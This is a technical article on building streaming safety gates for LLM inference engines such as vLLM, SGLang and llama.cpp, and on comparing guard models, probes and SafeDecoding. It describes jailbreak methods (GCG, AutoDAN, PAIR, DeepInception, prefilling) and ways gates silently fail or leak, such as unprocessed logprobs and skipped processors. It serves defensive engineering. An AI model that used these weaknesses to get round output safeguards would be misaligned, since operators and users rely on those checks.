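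A gate that forces a refusal changes the top token, so this method has to return False. A developer could easily return True by mistake, for example by copying min-p's code or by reasoning that the gate leaves almost every request alone.

If the method returns True, whether the gate works depends on other users' requests. Suppose the burglar's request uses greedy decoding and one other user's request uses sampling. The gate runs, raises an alarm and forces "I can't". When the other user's answer ends, every remaining request is greedy, so vLLM skips the gate and the model continues from "I can't" without it. If all the requests were greedy from the start, the gate would never change any scores.

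vLLM still calls update_state() on a skipped processor. An operator who counts how often the gate runs should therefore put the counter in apply(), or the count will look normal while the gate does nothing.

### Who can load a gate

In version 0 of vLLM, the calling program could supply its own processor function with each request. Version 1 removed this feature, according to vLLM. The engine now loads all processors when it starts, and adding or removing one requires a restart.

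The developers made this change as part of a general redesign, but it also affects who controls the gate. Someone who can only send requests can't remove the gate or add a second processor to cancel it. However, a developer who rents access to another company's vLLM server can't add a gate inside the engine, so they have to check the text after it leaves the server.

The operator can name the gate's class in the command that starts the server, or install the gate as a Python package that registers itself with vLLM. vLLM loads registered packages at every start, so an organisation with many servers doesn't need each administrator to remember an extra option. If a package fails to load, the engine doesn't start.

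Two other failures are silent. YingxuH (2026), in *[Bugfix] Include entry-point logits processor plugins in output token…*, describes a bug in how vLLM decided whether processors needed the generated tokens. The code considered only processors named in the start command, so installed packages received placeholders instead of real tokens. A gate with this problem would run at every step but have no text to classify. The other failure occurs on TPUs, Google's AI chips, where vLLM's version 1 code returns an empty list of custom processors even if the operator has named a gate in the start command.

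Clients can also send settings to a processor in a field called vllm_xargs. vLLM's example processor does nothing unless the request contains a particular setting. NVIDIA's *Custom Logits Processing*, which covers a packaged version of vLLM, also describes processors that change only the rows for requests that opt in. Opting in works for a stylistic feature, but a safety gate built this way would not act on requests that omit the setting. A gate should be on by default, and the operator should set its threshold.

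The log probabilities that vLLM returns can also undermine a gate. By default, vLLM calculates them before the processors run. A client who requests the most likely tokens alongside a forced refusal can therefore see which tokens the model ranked highest at each step before the gate intervened. The operator can set `--logprobs-mode` to return processed values instead.

### A new interface with different mistakes

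vLLM has since replaced the part of the engine that prepares inputs and runs the model. According to vLLM's *v0.29.0*, the new part, Model Runner V2, is now the default for all models, although the old one remains for a few models on AMD hardware and for some features that the new one lacks. In March 2026, vLLM's *Model Runner V2* still listed logits processors among the unsupported features. The new runner now has its own processor interface, which vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* describes. It rejects classes written for the old interface with an error, so a version 1 gate needs a rewrite.

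vLLM's *Model Runner V2 Design Document* explains that each request in the new runner keeps one numbered slot until it finishes or the engine pauses it. The rows of the score table still change order at every step, but apply() also receives a list that gives the slot for each row. A gate that stores alarms by slot can use this list to find them instead of tracking how rows move. The methods update_state() and is_argmax_invariant() no longer exist.

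vLLM reuses slots, and it doesn't tell the processor when a request ends. The gate therefore has to erase the previous user's alarm when a new request arrives:

```python
def add_request(self, slot, params):
    self.alarm[slot] = -1     # -1 means no alarm
    return True               # the gate may change this request's scores
```

Without the second line, the onion soup user could get an alarm left over from someone whose request is no longer in the batch. The third line prevents a repeat of the is_argmax_invariant() problem. If the gate returned False because a new request has no alarm yet, vLLM could skip the gate whenever no other request in the batch needed a processor.

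The documentation's example keeps one list of settings in ordinary memory and another on the GPU, and copies the whole first list over the second whenever a request arrives. This is harmless for settings that never change during an answer. But if a gate built from this example records its alarms only on the GPU, every new request erases all the alarms in progress. For example, if B's refusal has reached "I can't" when E joins, B's alarm is lost. The gate should record alarms in both lists or copy only the slots that have changed.

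The engine can also pause a request, for example when memory runs short. When the engine resumes the request, it adds it again as if it were new, which resets the alarm. The gate therefore has to run its classifier on the existing text as soon as the request is added, instead of waiting for the next scheduled check.

The new runner is fast partly because the CPU prepares the next step while the GPU works on the current one. RefusalGate would interrupt this overlap by moving tokens to the CPU, turning them into text and waiting for the classifier. Every user in the batch would wait, including those whose answers weren't due for a check.

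### Custom gates and speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, one request can have several rows in the score table, one for each drafted token. A comment in version 1's source code gives an example with three requests that have two, three and one drafted tokens. vLLM puts their scores in six rows:

| Row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

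If a gate changes row 2 to stop request 2, it interferes with request 1. In version 1, apply() receives only the scores, and the built-in processor that enforces a minimum answer length needs a separate method to find which rows to change. The new interface gives every custom processor the mapping in the second line of the table, along with each row's position in the text.

A gate that forces a refusal also needs the position. Suppose request 1 has an alarm and the refusal is "I cannot help". The gate should force "I" in row 2, "cannot" in row 3 and "help" in row 4. If the small model has drafted "has no lock", the engine replaces "has" with "I" and throws away the other two words. The refusal then advances by one token per pass, as it would without speculative decoding.

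Now suppose the gate forces "I" in all three rows. The result is the same for the draft "has no lock", so a quick test might not catch the mistake. But if the small model guessed "I cannot help", the engine accepts "I", replaces "cannot" with another "I" and discards the rest. The answer then contains "I I", and a gate that calculates its place from the length of the answer continues with "help".

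Custom processors can therefore work with speculative decoding in current vLLM, but only if the processor's author has planned for it. One of vLLM's own examples, a repetition penalty called DRY, doesn't support the combination and raises an error at startup if speculative decoding is on. A gate that hasn't been tested with drafted tokens should do the same, because an engine that won't start is much easier to notice than a gate that misses some requests.

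### SGLang and TensorRT-LLM through Dynamo

NVIDIA Dynamo runs models on groups of servers, using vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM as the engine. It defines one processor interface for all three, but how much of that interface works depends on the engine. A processor receives the same inputs as in transformers but changes the scores in place.

TensorRT-LLM supports custom gates. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* gives an example that attaches a processor object to a single request. The batch size has to be 1, and beam search doesn't work. RefusalGate would need a few edits, one of them easy to miss. It calls `scores.clone()` and returns a changed copy, but Dynamo requires processors to change the original table and not return a new one. If that line stays in, the gate will most likely have no effect on the model's answers.

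SGLang accepts custom processors only if the operator starts the server with a special option. Each request then carries the processor as a serialized Python class, meaning code stored as data that another program can restore. SGLang passes the processor the scores and the request's settings, but not the text or the current position. According to NVIDIA, Dynamo's adapter tracks the position by counting its own calls. This is enough to force a fixed sentence, but not to run a gate that depends on the answer's text. The adapter also receives no signal when a request ends, so its list of counters keeps growing for as long as the server runs.

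In SGLang, the processor comes with the request, so whoever writes the request decides whether to include the gate. To enforce the gate, a host would need its own program in front of SGLang that adds the gate to every request and blocks direct access to the server. That program should also remove any processor a user sends, because the server might otherwise run the user's code.

Dynamo currently supplies only a test processor for vLLM and SGLang, which makes the model answer "Hello world!". NVIDIA has postponed general support for loading custom processors. It notes that vLLM can't accept a live Python object with a request, so a loader would have to work differently for vLLM than for TensorRT-LLM.

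Large installations sometimes process the prompt and generate the answer on separate machines. The machine that processes the prompt also produces the first token of the answer, and Dynamo's test processor is inactive on that machine. This hardly affects a gate that classifies text every 16 tokens, but a gate meant to replace "Sure" with "Sorry" at the start of an answer would begin one token too late.

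### Rewriting a processor from llama.cpp

llama.cpp is written in C++, so it can't load a Python class like RefusalGate directly. Somebody has to write the gate again in C++, or check the text in another program.

The DRY penalty shows how much work such a rewrite can take, in this case from llama.cpp to vLLM. DRY began in a program called text-generation-webui, and programmers then rewrote it for koboldcpp, for llama.cpp and finally for vLLM. The rule fits on one line. If a token would extend a repeated passage of L tokens, its logit falls by

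multiplier × base^(L − allowed length)

With a multiplier of 0.8, a base of 1.75 and an allowed length of 2, the penalty for a six-token repeat is 0.8 × 1.75^4, or about 7.5. This divides the token's odds by about 1,800.

The vLLM version still runs to hundreds of lines, and its comments list small differences from llama.cpp. By default, llama.cpp looks for repeats in the last 64 tokens, while the vLLM version searches the whole text. Number format also affects the formula for the largest allowed exponent, which for a base of 2 gives 128 in llama.cpp's 32-bit arithmetic but 127 in ordinary 64-bit Python. Rounding could affect a risk threshold in the same way, with one engine scoring a text 0.8000 and raising an alarm while another scores it 0.7999 and lets it through.

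The programmer who wrote the vLLM version kept a slow, simple copy of the llama.cpp method as a reference. A gate's developer could similarly publish a few hundred example answers, marking the exact token in each at which the gate should raise an alarm. Anyone who ports the gate could then check their version against these examples.

Gates that need only text are much easier to move. A program between the engine and the user, such as NVIDIA's guardrails toolkit, works much the same in front of vLLM or llama.cpp. It can't change scores or read hidden states, but it is unaffected when the engine moves rows or reuses slots, and it keeps working after most engine updates.

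### Shipping the gate in the model's repository

Instead of leaving this work to operators, a publisher can include a gate with the model. On the Hugging Face Hub, the site where most open-weights models appear, a repository with its own generation code looks roughly like this:

```
my-model/
    README.md
    config.json
    generation_config.json
    model.safetensors         (the weights)
    tokenizer.json
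    custom_generate/
        generate.py           (the gate and its loop)
        requirements.txt      (other software the gate needs)
```

When a user loads this model in transformers and agrees to run its code, the function in generate.py replaces the library's generate(). The rest of the user's program can stay the same. If the gate needs a classifier library that isn't installed, Hugging Face's code raises an error instead of generating text without the gate.

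A user can also apply the gate to another model, such as Qwen, by loading that model and passing the name of the gate's repository as `custom_generate`. One carefully tested gate could therefore serve many models in transformers. This works better for a gate that reads text than for one that uses a probe, because a probe trained on one model's hidden states usually doesn't work on another's.

The user consents to running the repository's code, including the gate, by setting `trust_remote_code=True`. Without that setting, the gate doesn't run. The library used to require the setting only for `custom_generate` code loaded from the Hub. It ran code from local folders without it, treating that code as trusted. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* extended the requirement to local folders. This makes sense, because downloading a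 folder doesn't make its code safer. Operators who load a gate from a local folder have to add the setting when they update transformers.

A gate stored in a model's custom_generate folder does not run if other software does not load that folder. For example, manueldeprada's *sampling* repository contains a small Llama-type model with a custom_generate folder. The weights file takes up 269 MB of the repository's 272 MB, and other software can load it with the tokenizer and settings without opening the folder. vLLM does this because it has its own decoding loop. For some models it uses the forward-pass code from transformers, but it still chooses the tokens itself. Converting the weights to GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, also leaves out the folder's generate.py.

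In these cases, operators can lose the gate by accident. A school might test a model with its gate in transformers, switch to vLLM because its homework assistant has become popular, and lose the gate without any error message. A publisher who wants to prevent this should also ship a vLLM package and list in the README which engines have a working gate. The README should also include a harmless test prompt that always triggers the refusal, so that operators can check the gate each time they switch engines.

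### Running downloaded code for safety's sake

A publisher who asks users to set `trust_remote_code=True` is asking them to let the code in `generate.py` do anything their own programs can do, such as read private files or send them over the internet. The safetensors format exists partly so that people can download weights without taking this risk. A parent who installs a gated model on the family computer might prevent some harmful answers but give a stranger's program access to the family's documents.

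The setting also lets transformers run custom code in the repository other than the gate, including code that defines the model. A user may consent to one version of the code and later receive another, because the publisher has changed it or someone has taken over the publisher's account. If well-known publishers routinely ask for this consent, users will get used to giving it, which helps anyone who uploads a malicious model with a reassuring name.

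The case for running the gate's code is that people routinely install software from the internet, and a gate from a well-known company is probably no more dangerous than that company's other programs. A generation script, unlike the model's weights, can also be short enough to read in a few minutes. A careful user can download one fixed version, read it and run it in an isolated environment without internet access.

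The extra risk is small for a company that hosts a model, because it has staff who can review the code and probably needs its own version for vLLM anyway. A gate in the model's repository usually isn't worth the risk for a private user who can't read Python, unless they already trust the publisher. They would be better off with a gate built into the program they use to run models. The repository could then supply only data, such as the weights of a probe, a threshold and the text of the refusal. This would work across engines only if their developers agreed on a common format. Even Dynamo's common interface, which covers just three engines, can't yet load the same custom gate on all of them.

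## How does a gate recognise harmful output before it is finished?

RefusalGate's `classify()` function has to judge unfinished answers, which is hard because later words can change the meaning of earlier ones. "First find a window that has no lock" sounds like advice for a burglar, but the sentence could continue "and fit one before you leave for your holiday". *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector that blocks a text as soon as it reaches the last word of "how to overdose", although the text is about preventing overdoses.

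Harmful answers can also start innocently. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) quote one in *From Judgment to Interference* that first calls poaching illegal and damaging to local communities, then continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide for people who want to do it anyway.

### Guard models and probes

The risk score can come from a guard model or a probe. A guard model is a separate language model trained to classify text, so it can work with any served model, including closed ones. Wang and colleagues tested several on the output of OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose hidden states are not public. A probe needs the served model's hidden states, so it works only for a model the operator runs.

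A probe can be tiny because the served model has already done most of the processing needed to interpret the text. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe with 20 million parameters. By comparison, the open-weights Qwen3Guard models, presented in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), range from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters.

The amount of computation a guard model needs depends mostly on how often it processes the same text. A guard built for complete answers starts from the beginning at every check. If it checks a 1,024-token answer every 32 tokens, it runs 32 times and processes 32 + 64 + … + 1,024 = 16,896 tokens, 16.5 times the length of the answer. A streaming guard keeps its results for earlier tokens, much as the served model does with its KV cache. When the Qwen Team timed both kinds, the streaming guard's running time grew almost in proportion to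 the length of the answer, while the other guard's grew faster.

Probes also process each token only once. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer, Kelp added 0.42 milliseconds per token, or 1.9% of the total time. In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 2.33 milliseconds per token, or 12.4%, for a more elaborate probe with about 16 million trainable parameters.

Running a guard model in parallel with the served model can avoid much of the delay from its checks. The 4-billion-parameter guard in *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes 36 milliseconds per check, while the served model writes the next ten or so tokens. In the paper's simulation, the user waited only for the final check at generation speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. This works only if the guard doesn't slow down the served model by competing for the same GPU.

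Guard models are much easier to move to another served model. Wang and colleagues used the same guards for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. With the smallest streaming Qwen3Guard, 17.2% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4o and 8.6% against DeepSeek-R1, though these figures depend partly on how often each model refuses without the guard.

Each served model needs its own trained probe, but the training data can come from another model. Li, Wu and colleagues trained a probe for Qwen3-8B on answers from the larger Qwen3-14B, and it did almost as well as one trained on Qwen3-8B's own answers. Answers from Llama-3.1-8B, which belongs to a different model family, worked notably worse. Training took about an hour for 9,000 examples. That is little time for a company that serves one model to many users, but a private user who often switches models is better off with a guard model.

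### Where does the harm begin?

Most safety datasets label only complete answers, and a detector trained on complete answers does badly on unfinished ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter detector this way. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when it checked each answer once, at the end, and 36.8% when it ran after every token.

Li, Sheng and colleagues trained their own detector, the Streaming Content Monitor, with a label on every token. They built this guard model in several sizes from Qwen2.5 and made a dataset for it, FineHarm, with about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers. A language model labelled each sentence, and a grammar program then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in every harmful sentence as harmful and the remaining words as harmless. This is crude, since it would mark "window" as harmful in the burglar's answer. They had first asked a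 capable language model to pick out the harmful words, but they found its labels worse.

During training, a second scorer judges the complete answer, and the monitor pays a penalty when the two disagree:

penalty = −log(1 − c + c·t)

Here c is the score of the complete answer and t is the highest score of any token. If c is 0.9, the penalty is 1.27 when t is 0.2 but only 0.09 when t is 0.9. The penalty pushes the monitor to find at least one harmful token in every harmful answer.

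The largest version caught 97.2% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless ones. On average, the monitor flagged an answer 18% of the way through. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words, enough for several steps of instructions. The test answers came from FineHarm too, so the monitor would probably do worse on text from other sources.

The Qwen Team labelled tokens more carefully. For each prefix of a harmful answer, several language models wrote possible continuations, and a guard model judged them. If it judged at least 85% unsafe or controversial, a large language model then judged the prefix alone. The team marked the start of the harm at the first token where both tests were positive. The second test is necessary because models may continue a harmless prefix in a harmful way. Most continuations of "First find a window" might describe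 a burglary if the user has asked for one, but the words themselves are harmless.

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard is only about two points less accurate than the version that reads complete answers. In 86% of 813 test answers, it first raised an alarm in the sentence where human annotators had marked the start of the harm. It did worse on models that write out their reasoning before they answer, where it detected the harm within the first 128 tokens in only 66.8% of cases.

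Kelp doesn't need token labels, because Li, Wu and colleagues assume that every harmful answer starts harmlessly. In training, the first ten tokens always count as harmless, and the last ten get the label of the whole answer. The assumption is wrong for an answer that is harmful from the first word. Kelp also keeps a running memory of the risk, which it updates at every token:

new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × new evidence

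The probe computes z from the text so far. In a simplified version with a single number, the old memory might be 0.1 and the new evidence 0.9. The memory rises to 0.18 if z is 0.1 and to 0.74 if z is 0.8, so it changes faster when the evidence is stronger.

ADTGuard starts with the label of the complete answer on every token and then corrects these labels with its own scores. After each round of training, the code looks at where the risk score rose. It computes c, the share of the total rise that has happened by each token, and sets the next round's target to

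target = β + (1 − β)·c

The weight β is 1 in the first round, then 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0. For the burglar's answer, with invented scores and each pair of words treated as one token, this gives:

| | First find | a window | that has | no lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the previous round | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Share of the rise so far, c | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Target when β = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 |
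| Target when β = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

By the last round, the detector no longer has to treat "First find" as dangerous. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of correcting the labels, using 467 harmless and 533 harmful answers. Compared with keeping the original labels throughout, correcting them reduced ADTGuard's false alarms from 137 to 38 but increased the number of harmful answers it missed from 10 to 31.

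Researchers usually combine both kinds of error in one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

ADTGuard caught 502 of the 533 harmful answers, so its F1 score is 1,004 / 1,073, or 93.6%. The streaming version of F1 counts an answer as flagged if the detector raises an alarm at any point. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which presents a streaming safeguard that needs no token labels, uses the same rule.

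ADTGuard also has a complicated mechanism that chooses four layers to read at each token and combines their signals over time. The mechanism raised streaming F1 by only 1.5 points, from 86.1% to 87.5%, while the corrected labels added another 6.1 points. A developer with limited time should probably work on the labels before the architecture.

Comparisons between rival detectors are less reliable. Wei and colleagues report a streaming F1 of 85.9% for ADTGuard and 60.1% for Kelp on one part of StreamGuardBench, a benchmark that Li, Wu and colleagues built from the answers of ten open-weights models. Li, Wu and colleagues had reported 83.3% for Kelp on the same part. When Wei and colleagues reran Kelp, they attached it to the base version of Qwen3-8B, which has not had chat training, and this may explain some of the difference. ADTGuard leads by almost 26 points in Wei and colleagues' comparison,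 but by less than 3 when each team's own figure is used.

### How false alarms add up

A detector that runs at every token has many chances to make a mistake, and one false alarm is enough to spoil an answer. If each check has a false alarm rate of p and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a rate of 0.01% and 1,000 tokens, this is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%.

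| False alarm rate per check | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 5,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.3% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

To keep false alarms below about 1% of 1,000-token answers, a detector with independent errors could be wrong on only one token in 100,000.

In practice, a detector's errors are correlated. Neighbouring prefixes differ by a single token, so a detector that misclassifies one will often misclassify the next. Errors also concentrate in certain answers, so a page about overdose prevention may cause dozens of false alarms while an onion soup recipe causes none.

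When wrong flags come in runs, they spoil fewer answers than the formula predicts. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 100 tokens across 1,000 harmless answers of 1,000 tokens each, a rate of 0.01%. If the errors are scattered at random, they spoil about 95 answers. If they come in runs of 20, the five runs spoil at most five answers.

A gate can reduce false alarms by requiring more than one flagged token. Qwen3Guard's streaming version requires two in a row. If errors were independent and affected 0.01% of tokens, this rule would produce a false alarm in about one in 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. It doesn't help when errors come in runs of 20 tokens, because each run contains two flagged tokens in a row.

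The Streaming Content Monitor instead counts all flagged tokens from the start of the answer and stops generation when the count reaches a chosen number, k. When Li, Sheng and colleagues raised k from 1 to 10, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. Because the count never resets, false alarms also become more likely as answers get longer. If k = 2 and each harmless token has an independent 0.01% chance of being flagged, about 0.5% of harmless answers would be stopped within 1,000 tokens and 9% within 5,000. A gate for long answers should therefore count flagged tokens only in a recent window, such as the last 50 tokens.

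A gate can also protect against brief spikes by smoothing its scores, for example by averaging the last three. With a threshold of 0.8, a single jump from 0.1 to 0.9 and back would not trigger the gate, because the average only reaches 0.37, but three scores of 0.9 in a row would. Averaging can delay detection by up to two tokens.

Kelp is trained to produce smooth scores. Its training penalises changes in score between neighbouring tokens, especially drops in risk, because an answer that has become harmful stays harmful. Li, Wu and colleagues tested Kelp's running memory with and without this training, which also includes the assumption about the first and last ten tokens. The training raised F1 only from 84.3% to 84.6% when just the last token's score counted, but from 50.9% to 83.3% when any token could raise an alarm. A test on complete answers would therefore have missed most of the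 improvement that makes the detector usable for streaming.

Even good detectors raise many false alarms in these tests. ADTGuard's 38 false alarms are 8.1% of the harmless answers, and SentGuard's false-alarm rate averages 7.4% over five benchmarks. These benchmarks contain many sensitive questions, so the rate for ordinary requests is probably much lower. An operator should measure this rate per answer, on requests like those from real users.

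### Guessing how the answer continues

Repeated hits and smoothing can't fix a detector that consistently misclassifies a topic. Wang and colleagues' system, FreoStream, adds a second check. When a small streaming guard flags a token, a second copy of the guard with its own adapter predicts how the answer will continue, reasons about the whole answer, and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The gate blocks the answer only if both copies classify it as unsafe. For "how to overdose", the second copy might predict a list of warning signs and let the answer continue.

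Wang and colleagues compared FreoStream with other open guards. The results below are for GPT-4o, and lower is better in both columns. The harmless requests come from benchmarks designed to provoke refusals.

| Guard | What it reads | Successful attacks | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-0.6B | Complete answer | 22.1% | 10.6% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | Complete answer | 20.3% | 13.7% |
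| Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B | Each token | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | Each token | 24.0% | 11.4% |
| FreoStream without the second check | Each token | 12.0% | 28.7% |
| FreoStream | Each token, then a prediction | 12.5% | 7.2% |

The second check removed about three quarters of the wrong refusals, which was well worth the increase of only 0.5 percentage points in the share of attacks that got through. The results for DeepSeek-R1 show the same pattern with a smaller gain. The table also shows that a larger guard isn't always safer. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version stopped fewer attacks than the smallest version, though it also refused far fewer harmless requests.

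The second check takes time because it can generate up to 1,024 tokens. The served model keeps generating in the meantime, so a gate that shows text immediately may reveal the rest of a harmful answer before the check finishes. A gate that holds the text back until then avoids this, but the user sees a pause whenever the first check raises an alarm, even a false one.

FreoStream's better defence against attacks comes from extra training of the streaming guard. Wang and colleagues credit a method that takes the training signal from the reasoning examples and keeps only the part that agrees with the signal from token labels. According to their formulas, that part is c·g, where g is the update from the token labels and c is a number. With their settings, the full update is g + c·g = (1 + c)·g. This changes the size of each training step but not its direction, so much of the improvement may come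 from more training on token labels.

### Every token or every sentence?

Yu and colleagues argue that single tokens carry too little meaning, which makes token-level guards unstable and prone to false alarms. SentGuard therefore checks the text at the end of each sentence and shows the sentence only if it passes. These sentences average about ten tokens because they can also end at commas. Wei and colleagues argue that checks at the end of a chunk come too late, since harmful text may reach the user first, so ADTGuard checks every token before releasing it.

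SentGuard learned from about 56,000 complete and partial conversations in which the annotations mark the earliest unsafe sentence. Yu and colleagues compared it with the 8-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which classifies individual tokens. These are the results on four benchmarks from other researchers:

| Benchmark | Caught within two sentences: SentGuard | Caught within two sentences: Qwen3Guard | False alarms: SentGuard | False alarms: Qwen3Guard |
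|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

SentGuard clearly detects harm earlier. But the token-level guard raised fewer false alarms on two of the four benchmarks, which doesn't fit the claim that such guards are unstable. More importantly, Yu and colleagues ran every guard only at the ends of sentences, so they never tested a guard running at every token. SentGuard's advantage probably comes mainly from its training. When they trained it only on complete answers, the share of harmful WildGuardTest answers it caught in the first sentence fell from 83.5% to 53.9%.

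ADTGuard's tests have the opposite problem. On two parts of StreamGuardBench, Wei and colleagues ran ADTGuard at every token and the rival guards every ten tokens. ADTGuard had the best streaming F1 on both parts (93.6% and 85.9%), ahead of Qwen3Guard (92.8% and 80.8%) and SentGuard (82.9% and 74.9%). But as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, streaming F1 scores an alarm at token 10 the same as one at token 1,000, so it can't show that checking in chunks raises the alarm too late. They had also retrained SentGuard with labels for complete answers only, which may have weakened its ability to judge unfinished ones.

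One of ADTGuard's published examples suggests that the interval between checks matters less than its developers assume. A user asked for euphemistic jokes about someone's weight, and ADTGuard checked every token of the answer but raised its first alarm at token 105. By then, the user had received 104 tokens, including four taunts. Checking every ten tokens would have delayed the alarm by at most nine tokens, and a gate that holds each chunk until it passes would have kept those nine from the user. The criticism of checking in chunks applies much better to the default settings of NVIDIA's guardrails toolkit, which release up to 200 tokens before checking them.

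Checking every token before release also causes a small delay, because ADTGuard has to hold each token until the next forward pass produces its hidden state. In Wei and colleagues' measurements, the first token appeared after 127 milliseconds instead of 104.

Neither team ran the same detector at both intervals to compare how many harmful tokens reached the user and how many harmless answers the gate interrupted. An operator can run this comparison on stored answers before choosing an interval. Until then, a reasonable compromise is to score every token with a probe or streaming guard, average the scores over a few tokens, and release the text in chunks of about ten tokens. The user then waits a fraction of a second longer, and the gate has a little more context for each decision.

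## Can the gate tilt every token towards a safe answer?

RefusalGate changes an answer only after its classifier flags it, so it can't be better than the classifier. Other methods adjust the token probabilities at every decoding step. They compare the served model's probabilities with those of a second model, or with a safety score, and make a refusal more likely. The served model's weights stay the same, but most of these methods require training a second set of weights.

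### SafeDecoding

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) based *SafeDecoding* on an observation about jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. When they attacked the chat model Vicuna-7B, "Sure" was by far the most probable first token of the answer. But "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often begin a refusal, were still among the top tokens, so raising their probabilities could put one of them first.

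The gate tilts tokens using an expert, a copy of the served model with extra safety training. To train it, Xu and colleagues gave the model 36 harmful requests, twice each, and kept only the answers that GPT-4 classed as refusals. Training a LoRA adapter on these answers, at most 72, took less than a minute. They used the model's own refusals because training on public datasets tends to change how a model begins its answers, and the expert and the original model would then share too few likely first tokens.

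During generation, both models process the same text. If p is a token's probability in the served model and q its probability in the expert, the loop gives the token the value

p + α·(q − p)

With α = 0, this is the served model's probability, and with α = 1 it is the expert's. The default is α = 3, which moves the probability three times as far from the served model's value as the expert's value is. The following example uses invented probabilities for "Sure" and "Sorry".

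| Request | Served model: Sure / Sorry | Expert: Sure / Sorry | Combined, α = 3: Sure / Sorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into a neighbour's house | 66.5% / 24.5% | 30% / 60% | −43% / 131% |
| Make onion soup | 95% / 1% | 94% / 2% | 92% / 4% |
| Test the locks on one's own house | 90% / 2% | 75% / 17% | 45% / 47% |

The cook gets a recipe, while the burglar and the homeowner both get refusals. The homeowner is refused even though both models give "Sure" a much higher probability than "Sorry". At α = 3, "Sorry" becomes more likely than "Sure" whenever the expert's lead for "Sure" is less than two thirds of the served model's lead. An expert that is only slightly more cautious than the served model can therefore cause many wrong refusals.

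Values such as −43% and 131% are not valid probabilities. Greedy decoding, which Xu and colleagues used in their main tests, still works because it just picks the token with the highest value. For sampling, the code can set negative values to almost zero and rescale the rest.

Two restrictions limit the method's side effects. First, the loop chooses only from tokens that both models rank highly. It takes the top k tokens from each model and raises k until the two lists share at least five. Second, it combines the models only for the first two tokens of the answer, then continues with the served model alone. Combining them throughout would be slow and could make the answers too cautious.

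In transformers, the core of the method fits in a logits processor. This simplified version leaves out the shared candidate list and handles one prompt at a time:

```python
class SafeStart(LogitsProcessor):
    def __init__(self, expert, prompt_len, steps=2, alpha=3.0):
        self.expert = expert
        self.prompt_len = prompt_len
        self.steps = steps
        self.alpha = alpha

    def __call__(self, input_ids, scores):
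        if input_ids.shape[1] - self.prompt_len >= self.steps:
            return scores
        p = scores.softmax(-1)
        q = self.expert(input_ids).logits[:, -1].float().softmax(-1)
        mixed = p + self.alpha * (q - p)
        return mixed.clamp(min=1e-9).log()
```

The 2024 results looked excellent. The table shows attack success rates for four kinds of jailbreak. GCG adds a string of odd-looking tokens found by an optimisation program, and AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. PAIR has another language model rewrite the request, and DeepInception places the request in a ready-made fictional scene.

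| Attack | Vicuna-7B | With SafeDecoding | Llama 2 7B | With SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 4% | 32% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 4% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Generation took 7% longer per token on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2. On MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions, Vicuna's score fell only from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10. The expert alone scored 3.46 because it also refused many harmless requests, which is a good reason to use it for two tokens instead of replacing the served model with it.

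However, Xu and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the answer contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", whatever came after it. In 31 of 250 answers, the model first refused and then complied. On another model, Guanaco, SafeDecoding reduced DeepInception's success rate from 100% to 2% by this measure. But GPT-4 also rated the same answers for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.54, compared with 4.34 without the defence, so many of the answers were probably still harmful.

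SafeDecoding also depends on the served model already assigning some probability to refusals. On Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training, the DeepInception jailbreak succeeded every time even with SafeDecoding.

### When the harm starts later

A refusal at the start protects the user only if the model keeps to it. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, tested this with a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. For the burglar, the answer might already begin with "First find a window that has no lock". These are the success rates with 20 prefilled tokens, including those for SSD, the method that the paper proposes:

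| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34% | 35% | 6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 31% | 5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 69% | 69% | 10% |

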